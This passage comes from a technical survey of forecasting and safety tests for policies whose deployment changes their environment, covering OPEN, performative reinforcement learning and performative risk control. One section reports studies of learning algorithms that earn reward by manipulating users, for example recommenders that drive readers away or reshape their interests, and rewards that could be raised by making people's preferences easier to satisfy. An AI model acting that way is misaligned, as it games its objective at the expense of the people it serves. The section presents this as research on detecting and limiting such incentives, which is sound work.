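Chandak and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the error in today's estimate is uncorrelated with the error in the target, $w_i\hat J_{i+1}$. That assumption holds in the example above, but in general both errors contain $w_i$. For the always-running robot with exact rewards, the shared weight cancels the bias, and plain regression recovers 0.998. Because the size of the bias varies from case to case, an operator can't rely on the formula to remove it.

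### Yesterday's estimate as an instrument

Their remedy is an instrumental variable, a quantity correlated with the true value of a noisy input but not with its noise. The previous estimate, $\hat J_{i-1}$, can serve as an instrument for the current one.

Yesterday's performance estimate carries information about today's performance, because performance usually doesn't change arbitrarily from one day to the next. It is also uncorrelated with the noise in today's estimate. This holds even under active drift, where yesterday's events can change today's environment, so the two days' records aren't independent. Whatever today's environment turns out to be, importance weighting gives the right answer on average, so yesterday's estimate can't predict whether today's will be too high or too low.

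The method has two stages. It first predicts each day's estimate from the day before, which smooths out most of the noise. It then regresses the doubly weighted estimate for the next day on the smoothed values. When both fits are straight lines through zero, the two stages reduce to a ratio:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\, w_i \hat J_{i+1}}{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\, \hat J_i}$$

In the example with estimates of 0 and 20, the average product is 100 in both the numerator and the denominator, so $\hat\theta$ approaches the correct value of 1.

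The instrument also has drawbacks. For the always-running candidate, the numerator is zero unless the robot ran on three days in a row, which happens about twice in 2,000 days. When successive estimates are only weakly related, the denominator can also be close to zero, and dividing by it gives extreme results.

Chandak and colleagues found $\hat J_{i-1}$ too noisy to use in their experiments, so they replaced it with two other quantities from past episodes. One was the unweighted reward that the robot or car earned. This works when the old policy's performance rises and falls with the candidate's, as it does for the robot, where wear lowers both. The other was a version of the weighted reward, scaled by the weights recorded up to that point.

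### Weighting the errors

The remaining problem is that the weights in the target are huge. When the robot runs twice in a row, the target is $100\times 9.98=998$, and on all other pairs it is 0. The estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on how many pairs of consecutive runs happen to occur. If there are 30 instead of the expected 20, the estimate of tomorrow's performance is about 50% too high.

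Chandak and colleagues move the weights from the targets to the squared errors:

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \frac{w_i w_{i+1}}{\sum_j w_j w_{j+1}}\big(f(\bar J_i;\theta) - G_{i+1}\big)^2$$

Here $\bar J_i$ is the smoothed value from the first stage, $f$ is the rule being fitted, and $G_{i+1}$ is the reward the system earned. A pair of episodes now counts in proportion to how likely it would be under the candidate. For the robot, each running pair has the target 9.98 and all other pairs drop out, so it makes no difference whether there are 20 or 30.

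OPEN borrows from weighted importance sampling, which divides each weight by the sum of the recorded weights, so each share stays between 0 and 1. Weighted importance sampling is biased on small datasets. OPEN inherits this bias, and Chandak writes in his dissertation that he doesn't know how to describe it. A few pairs can still dominate the fit when their weights are much larger than the rest.

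### What the consistency theorem covers

Chandak and colleagues prove that the fitted parameter converges to the true one with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows. The theorem has four conditions. The fixed-rule assumption must hold with a single past value, and the ratio of each action's probability under the candidate to its probability under $b$ must stay below a constant. Successive estimates must be correlated, and both stages of the regression must use linear functions.

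Read literally, the condition on correlation fails in a fixed environment, because the episodes are independent and their estimates uncorrelated. The proof needs only that the average product of successive estimates is nonzero, which is true in a fixed environment whenever performance isn't zero.

If the motor keeps wearing down, the estimate never settles on the true value. The theorem describes what happens with unlimited data, but the robot's rewards approach zero as the motor wears, so later days add almost nothing to the estimate. After 10,000 days of the baseline, the motor's condition is about 0.14, and a day contributes less than 2% as much to the sums in the ratio for $\hat\theta$ as a day at the start. This matters for any damage that doesn't heal, because the most informative records come from the early days, and nobody can collect more of them.

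The theorem also doesn't cover the version of OPEN used in the experiments, which predicted each episode's performance from several hundred earlier episodes. When the rule uses two past values, yesterday's performance directly affects tomorrow's, so yesterday's estimate on its own is no longer a valid instrument. Older estimates could replace it, but Chandak and colleagues left the proof for later work.

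### The experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot, car and air ambulance simulators described earlier, whose condition depends on past actions, and on the diabetes patient, whose drift was passive. Each test again used 2,000 recorded episodes to forecast the next 200. They repeated each test 30 times for each speed of drift, where speed 0 meant a fixed environment.

In the robot simulator, the robot mostly walked under the old policy and ran more often under the candidate. In the other three simulators, the candidate was a policy that a learning algorithm had found to be nearly optimal without drift, and the old policy was an equal mixture of the candidate and random choice. The ambulance simulator has four ambulances serving 34 zones in a region of conflict, with emergencies of three priority levels. The dispatcher must decide whether to send an ambulance at all, because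 a busy one can't answer a more urgent call. In a second version of the robot simulation, the drift was purely passive, meaning that rewards fluctuated regardless of what the robot did.

The experiments compared OPEN with three other methods: Prognosticator, which extends the curve of each policy's past performance; weighted importance sampling on all the data, which ignores drift; and weighted importance sampling on only the latest 400 episodes. They measured bias, which is the gap between the average forecast over 30 trials and the true value, and mean squared error, which also rises when forecasts vary from trial to trial.

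Chandak and colleagues report the errors as graphs, without numerical tables. The bias of the estimate that ignores drift grew as drift got faster. The dissertation describes an earlier run of the experiments, without the 400-episode method, and has more detail on where OPEN did badly:

| Simulator | Drift | Result at speed 0 | Result with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Active | OPEN had the largest bias | OPEN did best, then Prognosticator |
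| Car on a hill | Active | OPEN had the smallest bias | OPEN did well, Prognosticator varied a lot between trials |
| Air ambulances | Hybrid | OPEN did well | At speed 2, OPEN had the smallest bias but a relatively large squared error |
| Patient, and robot with fluctuating rewards | Passive | The estimate that ignores drift did best overall | OPEN beat both other methods |

Chandak attributes OPEN's good result for the car at speed 0 to that simulator, in which the method that ignores drift happened to be more biased than usual.

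The ambulance result at speed 2 matters for safety because an operator has only one dataset and gets one forecast. OPEN's small bias means its forecasts were about right on average, but if they vary widely between datasets, that one forecast may be far off.

In the single robot run described earlier, the importance-weighted estimates were so scattered that the graph needed a much larger scale. The first stage of the regression smoothed them into a visible trend, and the second stage predicted that the decline would speed up once the candidate took over. The decline did speed up, so OPEN had correctly identified the candidate as harmful before anyone deployed it.

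These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra weight, because OPEN also beat Prognosticator under purely passive drift, where the weight serves no purpose. Testing OPEN without the weight on the robot and the car would have isolated the weight's effect, but Chandak and colleagues varied only the methods' settings.

OPEN predicted each episode from the previous 400, or from 300 according to another passage in the paper's appendix. Using 400 past values leaves about 1,200 of the 2,000 episodes as targets for the second stage of the regression, where even a linear rule has 400 coefficients. Chandak and colleagues say they had to stop the fitting early to avoid fitting noise. They chose the settings for both OPEN and Prognosticator by comparing errors across several values, which requires knowing the true future performance, and an operator wouldn't know that. This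 is less of a concern for OPEN, which was less sensitive to its setting than Prognosticator was.

### When performance hides the damage

Chandak and colleagues give an example where the fixed-rule assumption fails. A motor in an industrial machine degrades without affecting output until it breaks, and then performance collapses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's motor works perfectly for 1,000 runs and then fails permanently. After 1,000 days, the baseline has run about 100 times. In the records, always running earns 10 a day, whether the robot walked or ran the day before. OPEN correctly learns that performance has not changed so far and forecasts 10 a day indefinitely, but a robot that always runs from then on would break down after about 900 more days.

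The assumption fails because a new motor and one that has run 999 times perform the same now but will perform differently later. If no motor has broken yet, no statistical check on the records could reveal this. Such conditions may be common in practice. A patient can lose organ function for years before symptoms appear, and users can grow tired of a service well before they leave it.

Extrapolation is a separate weakness, even when wear is visible. The assumption requires a fixed rule for each level of performance, but the percentage loss can differ between levels. Always running wears the motor far beyond any condition in the baseline's records. If worn motors deteriorate faster than new ones, a linear fit on the early records will underestimate the damage, even though the fixed-rule assumption holds. OPEN therefore also needs the correct form for $f$, which the data can't confirm for unrecorded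 conditions.

### A forecast without an interval

OPEN returns a single number, and a safety test needs a lower bound. Small errors in the fitted rule also compound with each step of the forecast. For the worn robot that would earn 8.19 from running today, this is how the forecast for 500 days ahead depends on the fitted daily factor:

| Fitted factor | Forecast for always running | Compared with the baseline's 6.07 |
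|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 1.82 | Worse |
| 0.998 (true) | 3.01 | Worse |
| 0.999 | 4.97 | Worse |
| 0.9995 | 6.38 | Better |

Any fitted factor above about 0.9994 makes the harmful policy look better, so an error of 0.0014 is enough to reverse the decision. With a few dozen useful pairs and noisy rewards, the error could easily be larger.

Chandak and colleagues write that using OPEN "as-is in safety critical settings would be irresponsible". They describe a hard choice for practitioners between confidence intervals that assume a fixed environment and a method that allows for drift but gives no intervals.

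An interval for OPEN would have to account for the uncertainty in the fitted factor, the growth of that uncertainty over $L$ steps, and the dependence between records. If the baseline is the policy that collected the data, its performance is easier to forecast because all of its weights equal 1 and the forecast uses ordinary rewards. The candidate's lower bound is harder to obtain, and the difficulty grows as the candidate differs more from the policy that collected the data.

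No published work from 2023 to late 2026 appears to have added confidence intervals to OPEN or used it to search for policies. The closest results handle simpler kinds of drift.

*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* covers rewards that jump at known times. Its statistical guarantee treats only the newest interval's data as random and all older data as fixed, so it holds even if past actions caused earlier jumps, provided that nothing changes within the current interval. But the guarantee concerns how a policy would perform now, and the harm from active drift comes later.

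Shimizu and colleagues combine forecasting with a search for better policies. To predict a future Saturday, their estimator uses data from past Saturdays, counting each about seven times and applying the usual weight for the difference in policy. A reward model then corrects, as far as it can, for how the future Saturday will differ from past ones. In their framework, expected reward depends on the user, the date and the action, but not on which policy has been deployed, so the search can still favour a policy that gradually drives users away.

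Using OPEN to search for a policy would also require the missing confidence interval, because a candidate chosen for its forecast must still pass a safety test on fresh data. Chandak's dissertation lists using a policy to steer how its environment changes, and doing so safely, as future work.

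## 2022 to 2026: performative reinforcement learning

A bank's default model makes one prediction per applicant, but a policy makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the state in which it makes the next. People or machines that respond to a new policy can therefore change both its rewards and the states it passes through. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023; first posted in 2022) extended the theory of performative prediction to this case. Later researchers looked for optimal policies instead of stable ones, and asked how much stability is possible when nothing limits the response.

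### One policy in another policy's environment

In this framework, deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M(\pi)$ with its own rewards and transition probabilities. The states, the actions and the starting point stay the same. Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment responds fully and at once, so performance needs no episode number. Let $J^{\pi'}(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that $\pi$ earns in $M(\pi')$. As with the response gap, the superscript is the policy that shaped the environment, and the policy in brackets is the one that acts. The stable policy $\pi_S$ and the optimal policy $\pi_O$ are then

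$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} J^{\pi_S}(\pi) \qquad\qquad \pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} J^{\pi}(\pi)$$

These are the definitions from performative prediction, with policies in place of models.

Mandal and colleagues show that the two policies can differ even with a single state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy takes $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $1/2-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $1/2+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$, where $0<\varepsilon<1/4$. A music service might work like this if hearing more unfamiliar songs ($a$) makes listeners tire of them and enjoy the hits ($b$) more.

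Whenever $\theta$ is above zero, $b$ pays more than $a$, so retraining switches to always playing $b$. At $\theta=0$ both actions pay 1/2 and the operator has nothing to gain by changing, so always playing $b$ is the stable policy. It earns 1/2 per step. For any $\theta$, the policy earns

$$\theta\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta\right)+(1-\theta)\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta\right)=\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta(1-2\theta)$$

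This is highest at $\theta=1/4$, where it equals $1/2+\varepsilon/8$.

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the optimal policy yields a reward of 0.525 per step and the stable policy yields 0.5. An operator who starts with the optimal policy observes a reward of 0.45 for $a$ and 0.55 for $b$, so the passive forecast for always playing $b$ is 0.55. With enough data, the switch to always playing $b$ would pass a safety test based on that forecast, and performance would fall to 0.5.

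### Retraining with a penalty

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* to find out when repeated retraining converges. The occupancy measure is a table whose entry $d(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entries add up to 10. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in that state.

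The policy's performance is then the sum of $d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions. This sum is linear in $d$, so it has no curvature, and retraining without curvature can jump between extremes forever, as it can for predictors. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, called a regulariser, and maximise

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^2$$

The penalty favours policies that spread their visits evenly over states and actions, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

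The proof for predictors doesn't carry over, because it assumes that the operator chooses from the same set of models in every round. Each deployment can change the transition probabilities, and with them the set of possible occupancy measures, since the visits to each state must match the arrivals there. If a robot's floor becomes slippery, for example, there may be no policy that keeps it from falling.

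Mandal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by solving the dual problem, an equivalent problem with one variable for each state. The set of values these variables can take is the same in every environment. The researchers show that each round of retraining brings the variables closer to their stable values, and then convert the variables back into policies.

For $S$ states, their theorem guarantees convergence if

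$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transition probabilities to a change in the occupancy measure. With $\lambda$ at twice this threshold and $\gamma=0.9$, about 30 rounds bring the occupancy measure within 0.01 of the stable one.

The threshold for $\lambda$ is very high even for small problems. With 10 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed about 1.97 million. If there are two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 4.9 million. The rewards can change each entry of the occupancy measure by only about two millionths, so the stable policy barely depends on them.

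Another of their theorems bounds how far the policy reached by retraining can fall short of the optimal one, for a suitable $\lambda$. Leaving out constants, the bound in this example is about 126,000, although no policy can earn more than 10. The bound falls below 10 only if the sensitivities are below about seven billionths.

These conditions are sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary, and in the experiments retraining converged with much weaker penalties. Mandal and colleagues used a grid world, a simulated board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. A learner proposes each move, and several other agents can vote to override it. Ordinary cells reduce the reward by 0.01, some cells by 0.02, and hazards by 0.5. Each intervention reduces the reward of the agent who makes it by 0.05. The other agents plan on slightly altered copies of the board, so they judge routes differently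 from the learner. They adjust their behaviour whenever the learner's policy changes.

With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, retraining settled on a fixed policy when the other agents responded smoothly, but not when they switched almost entirely to whichever action looked best. For a fixed smooth response, retraining settled only if the penalty was strong enough, and a stronger penalty made it settle faster. Taking one step towards the best policy each round also led to a fixed policy, unless the steps were too large. These results don't show whether the final policy earned more in its own environment than other policies would have earned in theirs.

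An operator with finite data observes the new environment only through the deployed policy's actions. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the best policy for the new environment visits no state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as the deployed policy does. Importance weighting needs a similar overlap condition. Under their assumption, they prove that retraining gets within a chosen distance of the stable policy with a stated probability. Halving that distance takes about 16 times as much data per round.

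The convergence condition also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of states grows, and real problems can have millions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in features of each state and action, so its condition depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Its theorem also requires the sensitivity of the transitions to stay within a fixed limit, however strong the penalty.

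### Environments that respond gradually

People usually take time to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* models each environment as depending on both the deployed policy and the previous environment, and measures the strength of each influence with a separate number below 1.

 

If the policy stays fixed and the memory is 0.9, the environment's distance from its settled state shrinks by 10% each round, so closing 99% of the initial gap takes 44 rounds.

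Retraining after every round uses data from an environment that is still adjusting. Delayed retraining, which Brown and colleagues tried for predictors, keeps each reinforcement learning policy in service for $k$ rounds and trains only on data from the last round. The environment has nearly settled by then, so the penalty needed for convergence depends on the environment's response to the policy instead of its memory. With a memory of 0.9 and a response of 0.01, the penalty can be about 90 times smaller. In the ten-state example, it would still be around 300,000, ignoring constant factors.

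Delayed retraining discards the data from the earlier rounds. The paper's algorithm, Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining (MDRR), uses that data too, but takes more samples from later rounds because those are closer to the settled environment. Each round contributes $v$ times as many samples as the one before. With $v=1.1$ and $k=3$, the three rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. The operator then needs only 37% as many samples per round as with delayed retraining, and only about 9% when $k$ is large. The theorem requires $v$ to be greater than 1 divided by the memory, so the reduction is largest when the environment changes slowly.

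The experiments used a two-agent version of the grid world in which the second agent moved either 15% or 50% of the way towards its new response each round. Over 20 trials, MDRR settled faster than the other two methods at both speeds. The metric was the distance between each round's occupancy measure and the average over the last ten rounds of the same run, so a method that settled quickly on a poor policy would also score well.

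### Searching for the optimal policy

A stable policy can perform worse than the optimal one, so Chen and Huang (2025) search for the optimal policy directly in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase $J^{\pi}(\pi)$, its performance in the environment that results from deploying it.

To climb, the algorithm needs the slope, which depends on how the environment would respond to a slightly different policy. Chen and Huang estimate it by trial:

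1. Pick a random direction in which to change the policy.
2. Evaluate one policy a small step in that direction and another a small step in the opposite direction, each in the environment that it produces.
3. Divide the difference in performance by the distance between the two policies.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and move the policy part of the way towards the one that the estimated slope favours most.

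In the one-state example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, an operator at $\theta=0.1$ could try 0.05 and 0.15. These give rewards of 0.509 and 0.521, so the slope is $0.012/0.1=0.12$. The operator should therefore play $a$ more often, even though $a$ has a lower reward than $b$ under each of these policies.

Gradient ascent can get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal. Chen and Huang add a bonus for random choice to the objective and prove that, if the bonus is strong enough compared with the environment's sensitivity, any policy where the new objective has no upward slope is optimal for that objective. This condition is hard to meet: in the example with ten states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, it can hold only if the sensitivity of the transitions is below about two millionths, however large the bonus. They also assume that the rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, which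 excludes responses to cut-offs.

The number of evaluations grows with the inverse fourth power of the precision. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a precision of 0.1 takes about 10,000 evaluations, and a precision of 0.01 takes 100 million. Without a simulator, each evaluation requires deploying a policy and waiting for the environment to respond. In the paper's own simulation, the algorithm reached higher performance than repeated retraining, both with and without the bonus.

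*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trial deployments with a formula for the slope. Ordinary policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and account only for how a change in the policy affects which actions it takes. The new formula adds one term for the change in the rewards and another for the change in the transitions. In the one-state example at $\theta=0.1$, the ordinary term is the reward for $a$ minus the reward for $b$, $0.48-0.52=-0.04$, so ordinary training would play $a$ less. The reward term is $0.1\times(-0.2)+0.9\times0.2=0.16$. The two terms sum to 0.12, the same slope as the trial deployments gave.

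The two extra terms contain the rates at which rewards and transition probabilities change with the policy. An operator therefore needs a model of how the environment responds to the policy before using the formula.

Basu and colleagues prove that the best policy found along the way performs within a leftover error of the optimal one. For the family of environments they analyse in most detail, this error is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is half the full range of possible performance, from $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to $+R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy that earns 0 when the optimal one earns 10 would satisfy the guarantee.

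Basu and colleagues' experiment supports their method better than their theorem does. On the grid world, over 20 runs of 1,000 rounds each, their algorithm's performance rose from about 0 to about 18. A version with a bonus for random choice reached about 11. Ordinary repeated retraining stayed near 0, although its policy had almost stopped changing, and MDRR improved little. Basu and colleagues note that the grid world is the only benchmark available for these algorithms, so nobody knows how large the difference would be elsewhere.

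### Stability when nothing limits the response

All these results assume that a small change in the policy causes a small change in the environment. Farina and Perdomo showed that this assumption is unnecessary for predictors if the operator draws a model at random from a mixture. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found that this is only partly true for policies.

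Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability for a mixture of policies. In both, the operator draws a policy from the mixture, the environment responds to it, and the alternatives act in the resulting environment. A mixture is *globally* stable if no single alternative policy would earn more on average, and *locally* stable if no small adjustment to the mixture's policies would help. The local test measures how much better an alternative's actions are in the states that the deployed policies visit, while the global test uses the states that the alternative would visit.

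Local stability needs no assumption about the response. Mandal's algorithm keeps a set of action probabilities for each state. After each deployment, it raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards, and does so more strongly in states that the policy visited often. Drawing at random from the first $T$ deployed policies gives a mixture whose possible gain from local changes is at most

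$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. With ten states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, getting this down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, takes about 35,000 deployments.

Mandal uses a chain of $H$ stages to show that global stability can be impossible. At each stage the system picks one of two actions, and it earns a reward only if it survives every stage. In environment A the first action is always safe and the second fails with probability $2\varepsilon$. In environment B the roles are reversed. When a policy is deployed, the environment becomes whichever of the two gives that policy the lower chance of survival.

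In an example with ten stages and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the deployed policies choose almost evenly at every stage, and A and B each occur half the time. The system then survives with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Always taking the first action at one particular stage raises survival in A to 39% and lowers it in B to 31%, so the average doesn't change, and the mixture is locally stable. Taking the first action at every stage raises survival in A to 100% and lowers it in B to 11%, for an average of about 55%, so the mixture is far from globally stable. Mandal proves that every mixture in the chain environment falls short of global stability to some degree.

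The alternative would achieve 55% survival in the environments that the mixture produced. But if the operator deployed the alternative, the environment would become B every time and survival would fall to 11%.

Mandal recovers a weaker form of global stability by limiting how much the transitions can vary. Let $\varepsilon_P$ be the largest total difference between the transition probabilities of any possible environment and those of a fixed reference environment. Within this limit, the environment can still change abruptly when the policy changes. As the number of deployments grows, the possible gain from switching to another policy falls to at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P=0.01$, this bound is 9 and the largest possible total reward is 10, so the guarantee is weak unless $\varepsilon_P$ is much smaller.

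Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable. Mandal proves one lower limit using an environment with a hidden action, which gives slightly more reward than the others if the policy chooses it less than half the time, and slightly less otherwise. With 20 actions, no algorithm that has seen fewer than about 8,300 runs can guarantee a gap below 0.011. The chain gives a second limit, about 0.0008 with 19 stages, that holds however much data the operator has. The true limit is somewhere between these small values and 9, and may be much less than 9.

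### Policies that do well by changing people

When optimization accounts for a policy's effects on its environment, the policy can score higher by serving people better or by making them easier to serve. For example, a hypothetical news recommender might be rewarded for the share of clicks it predicts correctly. If it is right 90% of the time for half its readers and 60% for the other half, it scores 75%. A policy that drove the second group away would score 90%, and it would be performatively optimal if no other policy scored higher.

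In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learning algorithms pursue reward by changing their environment. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the algorithm learns as though it did not. A recommender trained only on immediate clicks has a hidden incentive to drive readers away, because the benefit comes later. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even when the reward stays the same.

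One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The experimenters instructed the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. In the terms of performative reinforcement learning, defecting is the stable policy and cooperating is the optimal one.

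Simple learning algorithms nearly always defected, as intended. Agents often cooperated when the experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They cooperated more with larger populations and more frequent replacement. The selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without population-based training, because its current and previous moves were usually the same and it credited the benefit of the previous move to the current one.

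Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing readers an article raised their interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Across 20 trials, population-based training made more accurate predictions than ordinary training and changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. It also caused larger changes at equal accuracy above 60%. These results show that the training method affects how much an algorithm exploits its effects on readers. The simulation assumes that recommendations change readers, so it can't show how much real recommenders change them.

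The algorithms of Chen and Huang and of Basu and colleagues exploit these effects by design, since they score each policy in the environment it produces. One defense of this is that changing people is sometimes the aim. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning whose predictions turn out false because drivers brake in response. In that case the change serves the designer's purpose, and an optimal policy is better than one chosen without accounting for its influence.

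Another reply is to design the reward to penalize harmful changes. Krueger and colleagues doubt that designers can score every possible side effect. Learning the reward from human feedback has the same weakness, because an algorithm could increase its reward by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

Context swapping is a proposed way to hide the incentive instead. Learners rotate among copies of the environment, so each learner's effects on a copy benefit whichever learner uses it next. In the simple tests, this reduced unwanted cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. The method did not work well in the news simulation.

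Aiming for a stable policy also removes the incentive, but it doesn't prevent the change. Ordinary training shifted the simulated readers too, only more slowly. An operator who wants to protect people from a particular change could limit it directly with a Seldonian constraint whose function $g$ measures that change. Testing the constraint before deployment would require a forecast of how people will respond to the candidate policy, which the safety test lacks.

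### The policies deployed along the way

An operator using these methods has to run every policy they produce, but the methods guarantee little about most of those policies. The theorems on retraining limit the distance to a stable policy. In the one-state example, that distance falls to zero in one round, while performance drops from 0.525 to 0.5. Chen and Huang's guarantee covers the policy their algorithm finally returns, but the thousands of trial policies around each intermediate one have no guaranteed minimum performance. Basu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the best policy of a run, and the operator must work out which one that was. Mandal's covers an average over all the deployed policies, so some can be much worse than the rest.

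As with predictors, a known sensitivity could limit the harm from a single deployment. Suppose an operator knew that a candidate policy would change the expected rewards by at most 0.01 and the transition probabilities by at most 0.01 in total. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound that Chandak and colleagues proved for passive drift then limits the response gap to 1, on a scale from −10 to 10. If the baseline had collected the data, the operator could require the candidate's forecast to beat the baseline's by more than 1, plus an allowance for sampling error, before deploying it.

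None of the methods above includes such a test, and using one would still require an estimate of the response.

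## 2025 and 2026: safety guarantees that allow for the environment's response

An operator that knows how strongly the environment responds can limit the harm from a single deployment. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete procedure on this idea, with a failure probability that covers every deployment along the way. The procedure solves a simpler problem than choosing a policy, because the operator already has a finished model and adjusts only one threshold.

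For example, a bank might use a model to predict each applicant's chance of default. It automatically approves anyone whose predicted chance is at most $1-\theta$ and sends the rest to a human reviewer. At $\theta=1$ it automatically approves practically nobody. Lowering $\theta$ saves work but lets through more applicants who later default, and applicants may also change how they present themselves once they learn the threshold.

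### Loosening a threshold in steps

The loss here is the share of applicants whom the bank approves automatically and who then default. Li and colleagues want this loss to stay at or below a limit $\alpha$, measured on the applicants that each threshold attracts once it is in service. Their procedure starts at a threshold where the loss is zero and loosens it in rounds:

1. Keep the current threshold $\theta_{t-1}$ in service and record $n$ cases.
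2. Use those records to compute the loss $\hat R(\theta_{t-1},\theta)$ that each lower threshold $\theta$ would have had.
3. Move to the lowest $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\hat R(\theta_{t-1},\theta) + c + \tau\,(\theta_{t-1}-\theta) \le \alpha$$

4. Repeat until the next step would be too small to be worth taking.

The confidence width $c$ allows for sampling error. The last term allows for applicants' reactions, and $\tau$ is the operator's guess at how much those reactions could increase the loss per unit of loosening.

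Suppose the limit is 0.10, the confidence width is 0.02, $\tau$ is 0.3 and the current threshold is 0.8.

| Proposed threshold | Measured loss | Confidence width | Allowance for the response | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Passes |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | Fails |

Without the allowance, 0.6 would pass at 0.08. If the loss rises evenly between these two thresholds, the lowest one that passes is 0.68.

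The bank then collects new records at 0.68, which include the applicants' reaction. Suppose the measured loss at 0.68 is 0.05, while the estimate from the old records was 0.044. Adding the width gives 0.07, which leaves room to move to about 0.62. The bank gets close to 0.6 in two steps because it measures the reaction to the first step before taking the second.

### Why every step stays within the limit

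Let $R(\theta',\theta)$ be the true average loss of threshold $\theta$ on the data that threshold $\theta'$ produces. The bank needs $R(\theta_t,\theta_t)\le\alpha$ but has records only from $\theta_{t-1}$. Li and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

$$R(\theta_t,\theta_t) = R(\theta_{t-1},\theta_t) + \big[R(\theta_t,\theta_t)-R(\theta_{t-1},\theta_t)\big]$$

The part in brackets is the response gap, measured in loss. Suppose the distribution of losses moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of change in the threshold, measured by the earth mover's distance. Then the bracket is at most $\varepsilon(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_t)$. With high probability the other part is at most the measured loss plus $c$, which the rule in step 3 keeps at or below $\alpha-\tau(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_t)$. Adding the two gives

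$$R(\theta_t,\theta_t) \le \alpha-(\tau-\varepsilon)(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_t)$$

The right side is at most $\alpha$ whenever $\tau\ge\varepsilon$.

The bank picks the threshold after looking at the records. A Seldonian procedure would need a separate test set for this, but the bank doesn't, because the loss can only rise as the threshold falls. Let $\theta^*$ be the lowest threshold at which the true loss plus the allowance is within $\alpha$, a number that doesn't depend on the records. If the bank picks a threshold below $\theta^*$, the measured total at $\theta^*$ must have been too low as well, so the confidence bound failed at that one fixed threshold, which happens with known probability.

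Each repetition of a Seldonian test can add up to $\delta$ to the overall probability of failure. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating the maximum number of rounds in advance and dividing $\delta$ by that number. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold the bank deploys stays within the limit.

The smallest step that counts as progress is $(\Delta\alpha-2c)/(2\tau)$, where $\Delta\alpha$ is how far below $\alpha$ the final loss may end up. With $\Delta\alpha=0.08$, $c=0.03$ and $\tau=1.4$, that step is about 0.007, so going from 1 to 0 could take up to 140 rounds. Doubling $\tau$ doubles this maximum. If there are too few records to allow a positive step, the procedure leaves the bank at the safe threshold.

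### The credit-default simulation

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers, of whom about 10,000 had fallen seriously behind on payments. They drew a sample in which about 43% had defaulted. In their simulation, any applicant who could get approved by lowering their predicted chance of default by up to 0.3 did so, without becoming more likely to repay.

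The limit on the loss was $\alpha=0.3$, with $\Delta\alpha=0.082$, so a successful run had to end with a loss between 0.218 and 0.3. Each round used 2,000 records, and the allowed failure rate was 10%. The limit is fairly loose, since approving everyone would give a loss of about 0.43.

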